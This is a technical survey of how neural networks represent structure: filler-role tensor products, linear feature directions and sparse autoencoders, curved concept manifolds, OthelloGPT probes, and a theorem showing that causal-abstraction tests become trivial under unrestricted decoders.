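The claim that fillers are shared becomes more restrictive when their vectors have fewer entries than there are fillers. Suppose a third letter, C, also has a two-entry vector, f_C = (½,½). Then, for any W, C's contribution must lie halfway between A's and B's in each position. An analyst who had seen C only in first position could work out f_C and predict C's contribution in second position. The prediction would fail if the network stored C-in-second-position as an unrelated vector.

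Predicting pairs withheld from the fit is therefore the more direct test. McCoy and colleagues fit the formula without some filler-role pairs, such as C in third position, although the network itself had trained on them. They first tried this on models whose codes they already knew. The fitted formula predicted the withheld pairs when the model combined shared filler and role vectors, and failed when the model gave each pair its own vector. Most of the trained networks they then examined passed the test, a result that a free W could not have produced by itself.

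### One formula for many binding operations

Tensor products are large, since the product of two vectors with 1,000 entries each has a million entries. Other researchers have designed binding operations whose output is at most as long as the input vectors. These schemes, together with Smolensky's, are known as vector symbolic architectures.

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from 1991, bind fillers to roles by circular convolution. For a filler (f₀, f₁) and a role (r₀, r₁), the result is (f₀r₀ + f₁r₁, f₀r₁ + f₁r₀). For longer vectors, entry k is the sum of all products whose two positions add up to k, wrapping around after the last position. Each product is a cell of the tensor product, so the convolution only adds fixed groups of cells, which a matrix W can do. If we list the cells as f₀r₀, f₀r₁, f₁r₀ and f₁r₁, then W has the rows (1,0,0,1) and (0,1,1,0).

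The smaller result can lose information. With the letter and role vectors from the example above, A and B in second position both become (1,1), so AA and AB both become (2,1). Plate's method avoids most such confusions by using long random vectors, and it compares the noisy result of unbinding with a list of known fillers.

Ross Gayler's multiply-add-permute scheme, from 1998, binds by multiplying matching entries. Those products lie on the diagonal of the grid, so W keeps only the diagonal. Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes, from 1994, bind strings of bits with exclusive-or. If we write 1 for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1, exclusive-or becomes multiplication, and the same W works. But Kanerva's scheme also turns each sum back into bits by majority vote, which no W can reproduce.

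Representations with a separate slot for each role also belong to the family. A one-hot role vector copies the filler into that role's block of units and leaves the other blocks at zero. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, received seven letters at a time, each in its own block.

A fit of the general formula can therefore succeed whichever of these operations a network uses, so it doesn't identify the operation. McCoy and colleagues accept this, since they claim only that binding is multiplicative and that the bound pairs are added together. Even "multiplicative" is a weak claim, because it also covers a network that simply keeps each word in a separate place. A good fit also doesn't show that the network ever computes a tensor product. Smolensky described networks with special units that multiply a filler unit's activity by a role unit's. The networks that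 researchers now analyse usually have no component for computing tensor products, so how they produce vectors of this form is a separate question.

### Approximate symbol systems

Suppose the formula fits a network well but not perfectly. An eliminativist would say that the symbols are a rough summary, and a defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the network implements a symbol system with some noise. Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) takes a position between these two, arguing that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them. McCoy and colleagues call this view limitivism, because a network would become a symbol system only in a limit that real networks never reach.

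Smolensky compared the two levels of description to quantum and classical mechanics. Eliminativists can use this comparison to support their own view, since classical mechanics is useful but strictly false. Limitivists can reply that an approximation can still be the best explanation of why a system's abilities come in the groups they do. For example, physicists explain a planet's orbit using classical mechanics rather than the quantum states of the planet's atoms.

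McCoy and colleagues' most direct evidence for limitivism comes from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight language model. They trained a separate network, the decoder, to reconstruct a sentence from the model's vector for the period at the end of the sentence. The decoder reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from a middle layer's vectors and 96% from tensor product approximations of those vectors, even though it had never trained on the approximations. McCoy and colleagues infer that the decoder had learned to rely on a symbolic structure that the real vectors contain only in a noisy form.

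But the improvement may have another explanation. The vector for a period may also carry information that has little to do with which words came before, such as what is likely to come next. If that information overlaps with the code for the words, removing it would help the decoder even if the code were exact. So the experiment is good evidence that the vectors contain more than the formula captures, but weaker evidence that the symbols are approximate.

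Some inexactness may also come from the data being represented. Sun and colleagues observe that an idiom doesn't divide neatly into fillers and roles, and that the same is true of much visual data. They relax the definition so that a vector counts if it is close enough to a tensor product representation. But a view that tolerates departures is hard to refute unless its defenders say how large the departures may be and when they should shrink. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the relevant limit is unlimited training, unlimited size, perfect numerical precision or the absence of noise. The predictions differ depending on the limit. If it is unlimited training, for example, the fit should improve as training goes on.

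### The objection from independence

Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, argue that a brain could not achieve human compositionality by multiplying fillers and roles, because a product does not keep a variable independent of its value. In "fuzzy cactus" and "fuzzy penguin", the variable is being fuzzy and the values are the cactus and the penguin. In their experiments, people judged things that shared a role to be similar, even when they judged the same things dissimilar in isolation. In their simulation, the similarity of the tensor products for the two phrases depended on the similarity of cactus and penguin, which was close to zero.

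The simulation reflects a general fact about tensor products. The cosine similarity of f ⊗ r and f′ ⊗ r′ is the similarity of f and f′ multiplied by the similarity of r and r′. When the roles are the same, the second factor is 1, so sharing a role never makes two bound pairs more similar than their fillers. In the example with letters, A and B in first position have a similarity of zero because their grids have no filled cell in common.

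One reply is Smolensky's unbinding theorem. If the roles are linearly independent, unbinding recovers exactly the same vector for a filler whichever role it was in. Likewise, if the fillers are linearly independent, unbinding "cactus" from the first phrase and "penguin" from the second gives the same vector for "fuzzy". The variable and its value are thus independent for a decoder that unbinds, though not for one that compares whole vectors. The experiments don't show that people judge similarity by comparing whole vectors.

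The linearly transformed version can reproduce the judgments. Suppose W keeps the grid and appends the total of each column. The grids for A and B in first position still have nothing in common, but both have the column totals (1,0), so the similarity of the full vectors rises from 0 to ½. The objection therefore applies to plain tensor products compared as whole vectors, but not to multiplicative binding in general.

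A stricter idea of independence is all that remains of it. Two years earlier, in *A mechanism for the cortical computation of hierarchical linguistic structure* (2017), Martin and Doumas had required that a variable and its current value be represented explicitly and independently. Adding the vectors for roles and fillers would not show which filler has which role, since John + subject + Mary + object gives the same sum whether John or Mary is the subject. They propose using time instead. In their model, DORA, the timing of the units' firing shows which role goes with which filler, so each keeps its own representation.

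A tensor product fails this stricter test, because neither the role vector nor the filler vector is itself present in the grid. But the test is close to Fodor and McLaughlin's demand that constituents be tokened, and defending either one requires a reason why it isn't enough that later processing can recover the constituents. There may be such a reason if brains turn out to bind by timing, but that would not show what trained networks do.

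## The view that a representation is a sum of independent features

Most researchers who look inside language models start from something simpler than binding. They treat a representation x as a weighted sum of feature vectors:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each vᵢ is a direction in activation space with its own meaning, such as "positive sentiment", and aᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* counts 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis rather than test it.

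### Concepts as directions

The best-known early evidence comes from analogies between words. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of a small language model, king − queen roughly equals man − woman, as it would if changing a word's gender always added the same vector. How often such analogies work depends on the test. With the GloVe word vectors, 75% of analogies worked in one evaluation, but under 30% did on a larger benchmark.

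Researchers have since found directions in language models for the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude and longitude of places. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes another direction that separates true from false statements on many topics. The strongest evidence comes from steering, because it shows that a direction can affect the model's output, which a successful probe does not show. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they increased its strength, the model started writing about the bridge.

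But reading and steering support different claims. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the vector added to change a feature and the weights used to read it are different mathematical objects, even though both are lists of the same length. For example, if x = a(1,0) + b(1,1), adding (1,0) raises a by 1 and leaves b unchanged. The weights that read a are (1,−1), and adding those to x raises a by 2 and lowers b by 1. Steering with a probe's weights can therefore disturb other features, unless the feature vectors are at right angles.

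There are also theoretical reasons to expect directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that they arise in a simplified model of text generated from hidden concepts. According to the survey, proofs of this kind cover only a network's last layer. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied networks that learn two concepts, shape and colour, and asked whether the vector from "circle" to "square" is parallel for red and blue objects. In practice the alignment is seldom perfect. In their solvable model, it becomes perfect by the end of training if either the inputs or the training targets have no exclusive-or component, which is the part that depends on the combination of shape and colour rather than on each separately. The slot code has perfect alignment in this sense, and the mixed code has the worst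 possible.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

In a space of vectors with n entries, at most n directions can be at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. But most features are absent from most inputs, so a network can use more than n directions and tolerate some interference. Researchers call this superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to studies of word vectors.

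For example, three features can be represented by vectors of length 1 that point 120° apart in a plane, so the dot product of any two is −½. The representation x is the sum of the vectors for the features that are present. If only the first feature is present, the dot products of x with the three vectors are 1, −½ and −½, so a decoder that ignores negative numbers finds the right feature. If the first two are present, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, and the decoder still identifies both. If all three are present, the vectors sum to zero, so x is the same as if none were present.

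*Representational Capacity* (2026) explains that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of entries in a vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons when a network must both store and read them linearly, though non-linear decoding allows more features.

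Superposition makes features hard to find, because no single entry of the vector corresponds to one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that analysts train to find them. It turns a representation x into a list of feature activations z and then rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z usually has several times as many entries as x, and each column of W_d is the direction for one feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

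‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a λ that the analyst chooses, so the loss favors accurate reconstructions that use few features. Analysts usually fix the length of the directions, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. A common variant, the top-k SAE, keeps only the k largest activations.

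The sparsity term partly answers Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that a vector has indefinitely many decompositions. Yao and colleagues note that mixing the features with any invertible matrix and undoing the mixing in the activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged. With a sparsity penalty on each activation, the only such mixtures that always preserve the objective are those that reorder features or flip their signs.

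Sparse features need not be compositional parts, though. Suppose "black" is the direction (1,0), "cat" is (0,1), and a black cat is (1,1). Reconstructing (1,1) from the two features incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while using a single black-cat feature of length 1 along (1,1) incurs a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. If black cats are common and the dictionary has room for another feature, the penalty therefore favours giving the combination its own feature.

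### Concepts on curved surfaces

Joshua Engels and colleagues found that two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, represent the days of the week on a circle, with neighboring days close together. Independent directions would not capture this closeness between features. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, Tuesday would be as far from Wednesday as from Saturday. The survey treats circular representations like this one as counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions. The weak form, that some features are directions, is consistent with these cases but hard to refute.

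Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved structures for colours, temperatures and ages in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations gradually from one value's average vector to the next, such as from Wednesday's to Thursday's, the model's output changed smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the curved geometry.

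Their model of representations keeps the sum but replaces each direction with a curved surface, or manifold:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here mᵢ is a point on the i-th surface, fᵢ maps that surface into activation space, and only a few of the terms are present for any input. If every surface is a straight ray, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. A circle needs two directions, one for cos θ and one for sin θ, and neither direction represents a day. Bhalla and colleagues offer this additive model as a useful case to analyse and do not claim that networks fit it.

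An SAE could represent a circle with a small fixed group of features that span its plane, or with features that each cover a different stretch of the circle. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama and found something between the two, which they call dilution, where many partly redundant features share each curve. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that respond to the last digit, and so activate every ten years, and others that respond to the decade. The SAEs they analysed all explained more than 85% of the variance, so good reconstruction does not show that individual features are the network's own units. Dilution may also explain why steering with a single SAE feature often works badly, since moving along one direction takes the vector off the curve.

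### The cost of a feature for every position

Representing features as directions or curved surfaces does not solve the binding problem, since a sum with one vector per word is the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". The sums differ if cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are separate features, but a language with 300 nouns and 12 roles then needs 300 × 12 = 3,600 features. The filler-role view needs only 300 filler vectors and 12 role vectors, or 312 in all.

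The comparison of 3,600 with 312 leaves out the matrix W, which turns bound pairs into the network's vectors. If those vectors have 1,000 entries, 3,600 unrelated features take 3.6 million numbers. With filler vectors of 50 entries and role vectors of 6, W takes 300,000 numbers and the fillers and roles take another 15,072, which is less than a tenth as many in total. But with filler vectors of 300 entries and role vectors of 12, W alone takes 3.6 million, so there is no saving. The counting argument therefore supports the filler-role view only when the filler and role vectors are short enough to force some sharing.

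Unrelated features leave systematicity unexplained, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued. This is a larger problem than storage, since superposition makes room for 3,600 features. Analysts also have a practical problem, because an SAE needs enough examples of each combination to find its feature. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, suggest that "inspiring" and "architecture" may be common enough to find while "inspiring architecture" is too rare.

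They also describe a code that lies between the two views. To represent the ordered pair (x, y), a network could multiply x by one matrix and y by another, and add the results:

r = Ax + By

If A and B are random rotations, each feature v becomes two nearly perpendicular directions, Av and Bv. An SAE trained on such vectors would probably list them as separate features, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echoes. The list would not show that a single matrix, BA⁻¹, maps every first-position feature to its second-position partner. Finding one matrix that pairs up many SAE features would be good evidence for this kind of code.

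Wattenberg and Viégas speculate that echoes could also explain why the best direction for predicting a behaviour is sometimes a poor one for changing it. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous word's vector to the current word's. A probe for toxic language might detect the copy, while the model's next word depends more on the original.

The code r = Ax + By is a linearly transformed tensor product representation (TPR) in which the roles are (1,0) and (0,1), and W consists of A and B side by side. More generally, each term W(f ⊗ r) in the filler-role formula is a direction that represents one word in one position. Under the filler-role view, representations are therefore sums of word-in-position features, and these features are also built from shared parts. The formula also allows curved surfaces. For example, the filler vectors for the seven days could lie on a circle, and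 each role would then contain its own linearly transformed copy of that circle.

### Four methods from one fitted formula

If the filler-role formula describes a network's vectors, an analyst should be able to use it to derive the results of methods that assume only directions. Zhang and McCoy did this for four methods. They fitted the formula to their recurrent networks for copying and reversing strings, and to six larger models given sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 occupations and five verbs. When they replaced the recurrent networks' own vectors with the fitted ones, the output was correct 99.97% of the time. For the sentences, the formula explained 90–94% of the variance in the vectors of three sentence-embedding models, and 64–74% of the variance in the vectors of three language models at the final period.

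One can compute analogies by using the fitted fillers and role to find the effect of changing a filler, without running the network on two further sentences. These analogies were at least as accurate as those computed the usual way.

To build a linear probe, Zhang and McCoy subtract the constant b from the network's vector and apply an approximate inverse of W, which recovers the grid of bound pairs. They then unbind the role of interest and compare the result with every filler vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into one matrix of probe weights that needs no further training. For EmbeddingGemma, this probe identified the subject 100% of the time and a trained probe 99.8%. For ModernBERT, the figures were 89.6% and 99.3%.

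The built probes also tend to fail where trained ones do. In a GRU (a type of recurrent network) that reverses strings, a trained probe recovered the first token only 58.7% of the time and the built probe 57.3%. Yet the network's own decoder produced the right tokens from the fitted vectors almost every time. A decoder can therefore use a sum of fixed contributions even when linear probes cannot fully separate them.

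Zhang and McCoy built SAEs with one feature for each word in each position, or 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 features. A feature's activation measures how well the filler unbound from that position matches the feature's word. They compared these SAEs with ordinary top-k SAEs and with supervised SAEs, which learn from labels for which words are present. R² is the share of variance the reconstruction explains. Quality is the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence with its concept than on one without it, so 50% is chance.

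| Model | Top-k SAE: R², quality | Supervised SAE: R², quality | Built from the formula: R², quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.980, 72.52% | 0.968, 99.99% | 0.929, 99.77% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.989, 92.63% | 0.987, 97.26% | 0.968, 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.979, 80.84% | 0.965, 99.40% | 0.916, 99.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971, 94.11% | 0.998, 99.78% | 0.993, 94.92% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.984, 93.97% | 0.989, 99.85% | 0.982, 99.32% |
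| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990, 97.94% | 0.991, 99.45% | 0.985, 99.92% |

The quality scores are better evidence than the reconstruction scores that the formula finds the right directions. For OLMo-2-13B, the fitted formula explains 64% of the variance when given only the words, but the SAE built from it explains 98%. The SAE receives the network's actual vector, and its activations can take any positive value, so it can pass on information that the words alone do not determine.

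The fourth method, activation patching, replaces an activation from one prompt with the corresponding activation from another. One prompt was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the other had "actor" in place of "linguist". If a patch carries the subject, the model should complete the sentence with the other prompt's subject. Zhang and McCoy computed one prompt's activation from the other's by replacing one subject's contribution with the other's. Across layers and positions, the effects of these computed patches correlated with those of ordinary patches at r = 0.9998 for OLMo-2-13B, 0.99999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.99991 for GPT-OSS-20B. The average absolute differences between the two sets of effects were between 0.0005 and 0.0014.

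These results connect four methods, but they aren't evidence for shared fillers over separate word-in-position features. The sentences use 82 different words, and the fitted filler vectors have at least 128 entries, so the formula can give every word in every position an unrelated vector. Zhang and McCoy ran a separate test for sharing, using filler-role pairs withheld from the fit.

### Squares and colours in Othello

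Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for parts shared by directions that researchers already knew. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from 20 million game transcripts, without seeing a board. Linear probes can nevertheless read the state of each square from the network's activations with 99% accuracy if the possible states are "current player", "opponent" and "empty". The survey reports that probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75%, so the result depends on which parts the analyst looks for.

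With 64 squares and three states, the linear probes use 192 separate directions. Lee and colleagues instead trained a probe with one vector for each square, one for each state (which they call a colour), and a linear map M that turns the activations h into a grid B = M(h). The score for colour c on square s is

rₛᵀ B f_c

where rₛ is the vector for the square and f_c the vector for the colour. With 52 entries per square and two per colour, this TPR probe also reached 99% accuracy, using 56,582 parameters, or about 57.5% of the linear probes' 98,304.

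If the square vectors have 64 entries, such a probe can copy any set of linear probes, whether or not they have anything in common. Each square can have a one-hot vector that picks out its own row of B, and M can fill that row with any two readouts. Two are enough for three colours because only the differences between the scores affect the prediction. With 52 entries, B has too few rows for each square to have its own, so the squares have to share them.

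The same fact about differences accounts for most of the reduction in parameters. OthelloGPT's vectors have 512 entries, so two directions per square would require 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 parameters. The TPR probe uses about 86% as many.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the linear probes contained redundancy that any compression could exploit. They used truncated singular value decomposition, which replaces a matrix with the closest one of a given rank. At rank 80, with about as many parameters as the TPR probe, the compressed linear probes were 85% accurate. They needed rank 120, and about 50% more parameters than the TPR probe, to reach 99%. This favours the division into squares and colours, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the TPR probe was trained for accuracy and truncation only keeps the linear probes' weights close to the originals. A low-rank linear probe trained directly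 might have done better.

High probe accuracy alone is weak evidence that a representation is built from shared parts. As a baseline, Lee and colleagues replaced OthelloGPT's activations with a code that gives every square-colour pair its own random vector and represents a board as the sum of its 64 vectors. The pairs share no parts in this code, but a tensor product representation (TPR) probe trained on it also reached 99% accuracy.

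The difference appeared in the square vectors the probes learned. Lee and colleagues measured how well the number of rows and columns between two squares predicts the similarity of their vectors. For OthelloGPT, R² was 0.54, compared with 0.24 for the random code and 0.03 for a baseline that used boards with randomly coloured squares. So some of the geometry comes from the statistics of real games, but much of it seems to come from the network. However, the factorisation isn't unique. An analyst can stretch all the square vectors in one direction and adjust M to compensate, which changes the similarities but none of the probe's predictions.

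Lee and colleagues also changed OthelloGPT's activations to alter the colour of a square and checked whether the predicted moves became the legal ones for the new board. Edits made with TPR probes led to almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. Edits made with the linear probes' directions worked about as well, so the interventions show that the network uses this information about the board, but not that it uses separate representations of squares and colours. Lee and colleagues claim that OthelloGPT's linear directions can be factored into shared parts, but they explicitly decline to claim that it represents the board as a TPR or computes tensor products.

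## The view that structure exists only relative to a decoder

On the fourth view, a vector has parts only relative to the functions allowed to decode it. The strongest argument for this view generalises Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that a vector can be written as a sum in many ways. If analysts may decode vectors with any invertible function, rather than only by splitting them into sums, they can find almost any structure in almost any network.

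### Two older triviality arguments

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam, among others, proposed that a physical system runs a program if one can match the system's states with the program's so that both go through the same sequence. Putnam (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) later argued that this makes running a program trivial. Suppose a stone warms in the sun from 20.1 to 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees, and a program alternates between states A and B. If we match 20.1 and 20.3 with A, and 20.2 and 20.4 with B, the stone runs the program. Since the stone never returns to an earlier temperature, we can match its temperatures with any other sequence of states in the same way. Searle's example was a wall that, under some description of its molecules, runs the word processor WordStar.

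The stone matches the program only for the one sequence that happened, and the matching doesn't specify what would have happened with a different input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the usual reply, which Chalmers developed in detail, that the system must divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those in the program, even in cases that never arise. Philosophers generally assumed that such requirements would block the argument.

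Zadrozny's 1994 proof that one can recast any assignment of meanings as a compositional one makes a related point about language. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, re-encodes the meanings so that the code μ for a whole is always the code for its first part applied to the code for its second:

μ(st) = μ(s)(μ(t))

One can also read the original meanings back from the codes by making each code a table that lists the expression's own meaning and the code for every longer expression that begins with it. The table for "high" has an entry for "wall" that leads to the meaning "tall wall" and an entry for "seas" that leads to the meaning "open sea". The idiom "high seas" counts as compositional because its meaning is already in the table.

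Critics objected that such codes are not really meanings. Kazmi and Pelletier argued that by this standard each expression could serve as its own code, since "high seas" is built from "high" and "seas" and one can look up what it means. Lappin and Zadrozny, in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, reply that this would only repeat the language to be interpreted, while the tables do assign meanings. Westerståhl objected that two words with the same meaning can get different codes. Lappin and Zadrozny answer that this is unavoidable when exchanging the words changes the meaning of some longer expression, because no compositional code could then treat them alike. Both replies seem right, but the codes still look just as contrived, because the table for "high" gives the right results only because someone already worked out the meaning of every whole expression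 and stored it there.

The principle becomes a real constraint again if we limit how codes may combine. Zadrozny illustrates this with numerals. Adding a digit D to the right of a numeral N always gives 10N + D. Adding 7 to the left turns 3 into 73 but 42 into 742, so the digit's contribution depends on the numeral's length, and no polynomial in the two values works for all numerals. However, a polynomial of high enough degree can fit any finite list of numerals without zeros, so an analyst with a finite sample also has to limit the degree. In *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, Zadrozny later proposed counting only the simplest code that obeys the principle.

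### Why information content shows no structure

One might hope to avoid the choice of decoder by measuring how much information a vector holds about a part. Tiago Pimentel and others explained in 2020, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, why this doesn't help. A network computes the representation R from the input X alone, and no computation can add information about a property T that the input lacked:

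I(R; T) ≤ I(X; T)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If every input gets a different vector, the two sides are equal, because the vector determines the input. For four equally likely two-letter strings, the slot code, the mixed code and the strings themselves each contain exactly one bit about the first letter. A language model's vectors contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the plain text does.

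Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, almost surely gives different inputs different activations in each layer even before training, when its weights are random. Two inputs would get the same activations only if some random weight took one exact value, which has probability zero. Information content therefore cannot distinguish a trained transformer from an untrained one. How the later layers use the information might distinguish them, but testing that requires interventions.

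### Causal abstraction and a worked swap

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a detailed system implements a simpler algorithm. It describes both as sets of variables, each computed from earlier ones. The system implements the algorithm if its states can be translated into values of the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. The translation must hold even for states that no ordinary run would produce, so the stone would not count as implementing the algorithm.

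The standard test is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. An analyst copies some activations from a run on one input, called the source, into a run on another, called the base. The analyst then makes the matching replacement in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

Psychologists have long used a task that suits this test. A person or animal sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether both pairs show the same relation, either "same" or "different". As a formula, the answer is (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The obvious algorithm first computes two variables, B₁ for whether the first pair matches and B₂ for whether the second does, and then compares them. Geiger and colleagues build a small network for the task by hand. For inputs of 0 and 1, its first layer computes

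H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The sum H₁ + H₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and H₃ + H₄ works the same way for the second pair. The later layers output "yes" when the sums are equal.

| Run | Input | H₁, H₂, H₃, H₄ | First pair | Second pair | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | same | different | no |
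| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | different | same | no |
| Base, with H₁ and H₂ from the source | | 1, 0, 1, 0 | different | different | yes |

The algorithm also answers "yes" when B₁ comes from the source and B₂ from the base. Both original answers were "no", so the swap cannot have produced this "yes" by copying one of them.

Trained networks rarely store each variable in a separate entry. Suppose a network stores the sums u = H₁ + H₂ and v = H₃ + H₄ only as the pair (u + v, u − v). The base vector is then (1, −1) and the source vector is (1, 1). Copying the first entry from the source changes nothing, and copying the second turns the base vector into the source vector, so the answer remains "no" either way. But if we compute u and v for both vectors, copy u from the source, and convert back, we get (2, 0), which represents two pairs that both differ. The network then answers "yes".

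An alignment map φ does this conversion with an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates. The analyst assigns some of these coordinates to each variable of the algorithm. The analyst then applies φ to the base and source activations, copies one variable's coordinates from the source to the base, and applies the inverse, φ⁻¹, to get activations that the network can continue from.

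Atticus Geiger and others had earlier developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such maps. The analyst chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates per variable. The network's weights stay fixed while training adjusts φ until the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes φ as an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate the space but not bend it, so each variable occupies a flat subspace. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of new swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. In the original experiments, the search found no good match between single neurons and the variables of the equality task, but it did find one after rotating the space.

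The restriction to rotations comes from the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction does not require it, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without it.

### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task, some alignment map matches the two perfectly. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then 100% for every swap, including several swaps at once, as long as some input or earlier swap could produce the swapped values.

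| Assumption | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| One could number all the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | The vectors that arise in the network leave almost the whole space unused |
| Different inputs never share a vector in any layer | Each vector identifies its input, and so the value of every variable |
| In every layer, each possible output has some vector that leads to it | After a swap, a vector with the required output is always available |
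| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare coordinate in each layer | Each variable gets its own coordinate, and the spare one preserves what the algorithm still needs from the base run |
| The network solves the task | The network and the algorithm agree when nothing is swapped |

The first assumption holds for digital images and for text, since there are only countably many finite strings. The third assumption can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but this seems to be rare.

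The proof builds φ in two steps. The first handles vectors that arise without a swap in that layer. φ gives each of these vectors new coordinates, any one of which is enough to identify it. In effect, each input gets a serial number, which φ writes in every coordinate. If the base input in the table above is number 7 and the source is number 12, then with three coordinates φ turns their vectors into (7, 7, 7) and (12, 12, 12). Any coordinate can now represent any variable of any algorithm, because the serial number determines the variable's value.

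The second step deals with the mixtures that swaps produce. Copying the first coordinate, assigned to B₁, gives (12, 7, 7). No input has these coordinates, so φ⁻¹ may send them to any unused vector. The proof chooses one for which the network outputs the algorithm's answer, here "yes". There are countably many mixtures and uncountably many suitable vectors, so each mixture can have its own and φ remains invertible. The proof proceeds this way one layer at a time.

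A different algorithm copies x₁ into a variable and computes everything else in one step. If the first coordinate holds that variable, (12, 7, 7) combines x₁ from the source with the rest from the base. Both inputs begin with 1, so the answer should still be "no", and φ⁻¹ maps the mixture to a vector that makes the network output "no". Both algorithms fit the same network perfectly. In each case, the builder of φ calculated the algorithm's answer and the network only reproduced it.

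This result is stronger than Putnam's and Searle's because the match also covers what would happen under interventions. Geiger and colleagues make this comparison and conclude that causal definitions of implementation also become trivial if the map is unrestricted.

The second assumption matters because a network can lack a structure under every decoder if it has merged inputs that the structure must keep apart. Suppose a layer gives the inputs 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1, 0 the same vector because the answer to both is "yes". The first pair of values matches only in the first input, so no map from that layer can recover B₁. But Sutter and colleagues' proof about random transformers suggests that language models seldom give different inputs exactly the same activations.

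### The experiments

The theorem treats activations as numbers with unlimited digits, while a computer's have finitely many. It also doesn't establish whether anyone could find the map. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The simplest, the identity map, leaves activations unchanged, and the analyst only selects neurons. The second uses an orthogonal matrix, as in the original DAS. The third is a reversible neural network, which is non-linear and can always be run backwards. Adding layers makes it more powerful.

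Their first test used the equality task, with four numbers for each object, and a network with three layers of 16 units each. The trained network was over 99% accurate. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 others. With orthogonal maps, IIA for the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ dropped sharply in the third layer. With reversible networks, it was close to perfect in every layer. The conclusion that the network no longer represents the two comparisons in the third layer therefore depends on the choice of map.

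They then tested the network with random weights, before any training. Guessing would score about 50%, but the most powerful map reached over 80% IIA. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

Sutter and colleagues also used a related task to test the maps on networks whose algorithm was known. The task is to decide whether (x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆) is true. One algorithm computes the two bracketed conditions separately. The other computes the shared comparison, x₃ = x₄, and checks whether either of the remaining two is also true. They trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in particular neurons of its second layer, and another network to hold the second's. With identity and orthogonal maps, the built-in algorithm scored perfectly at that layer, while the other algorithm scored about 75% in the first network and 65%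 in the second. When the maps were reversible networks, the gap almost disappeared. This is the most direct evidence that powerful maps cannot be used to determine which algorithm a network uses. It is weaker evidence in favour of simple maps, because the variables were in single neurons, where simple maps were bound to find them.

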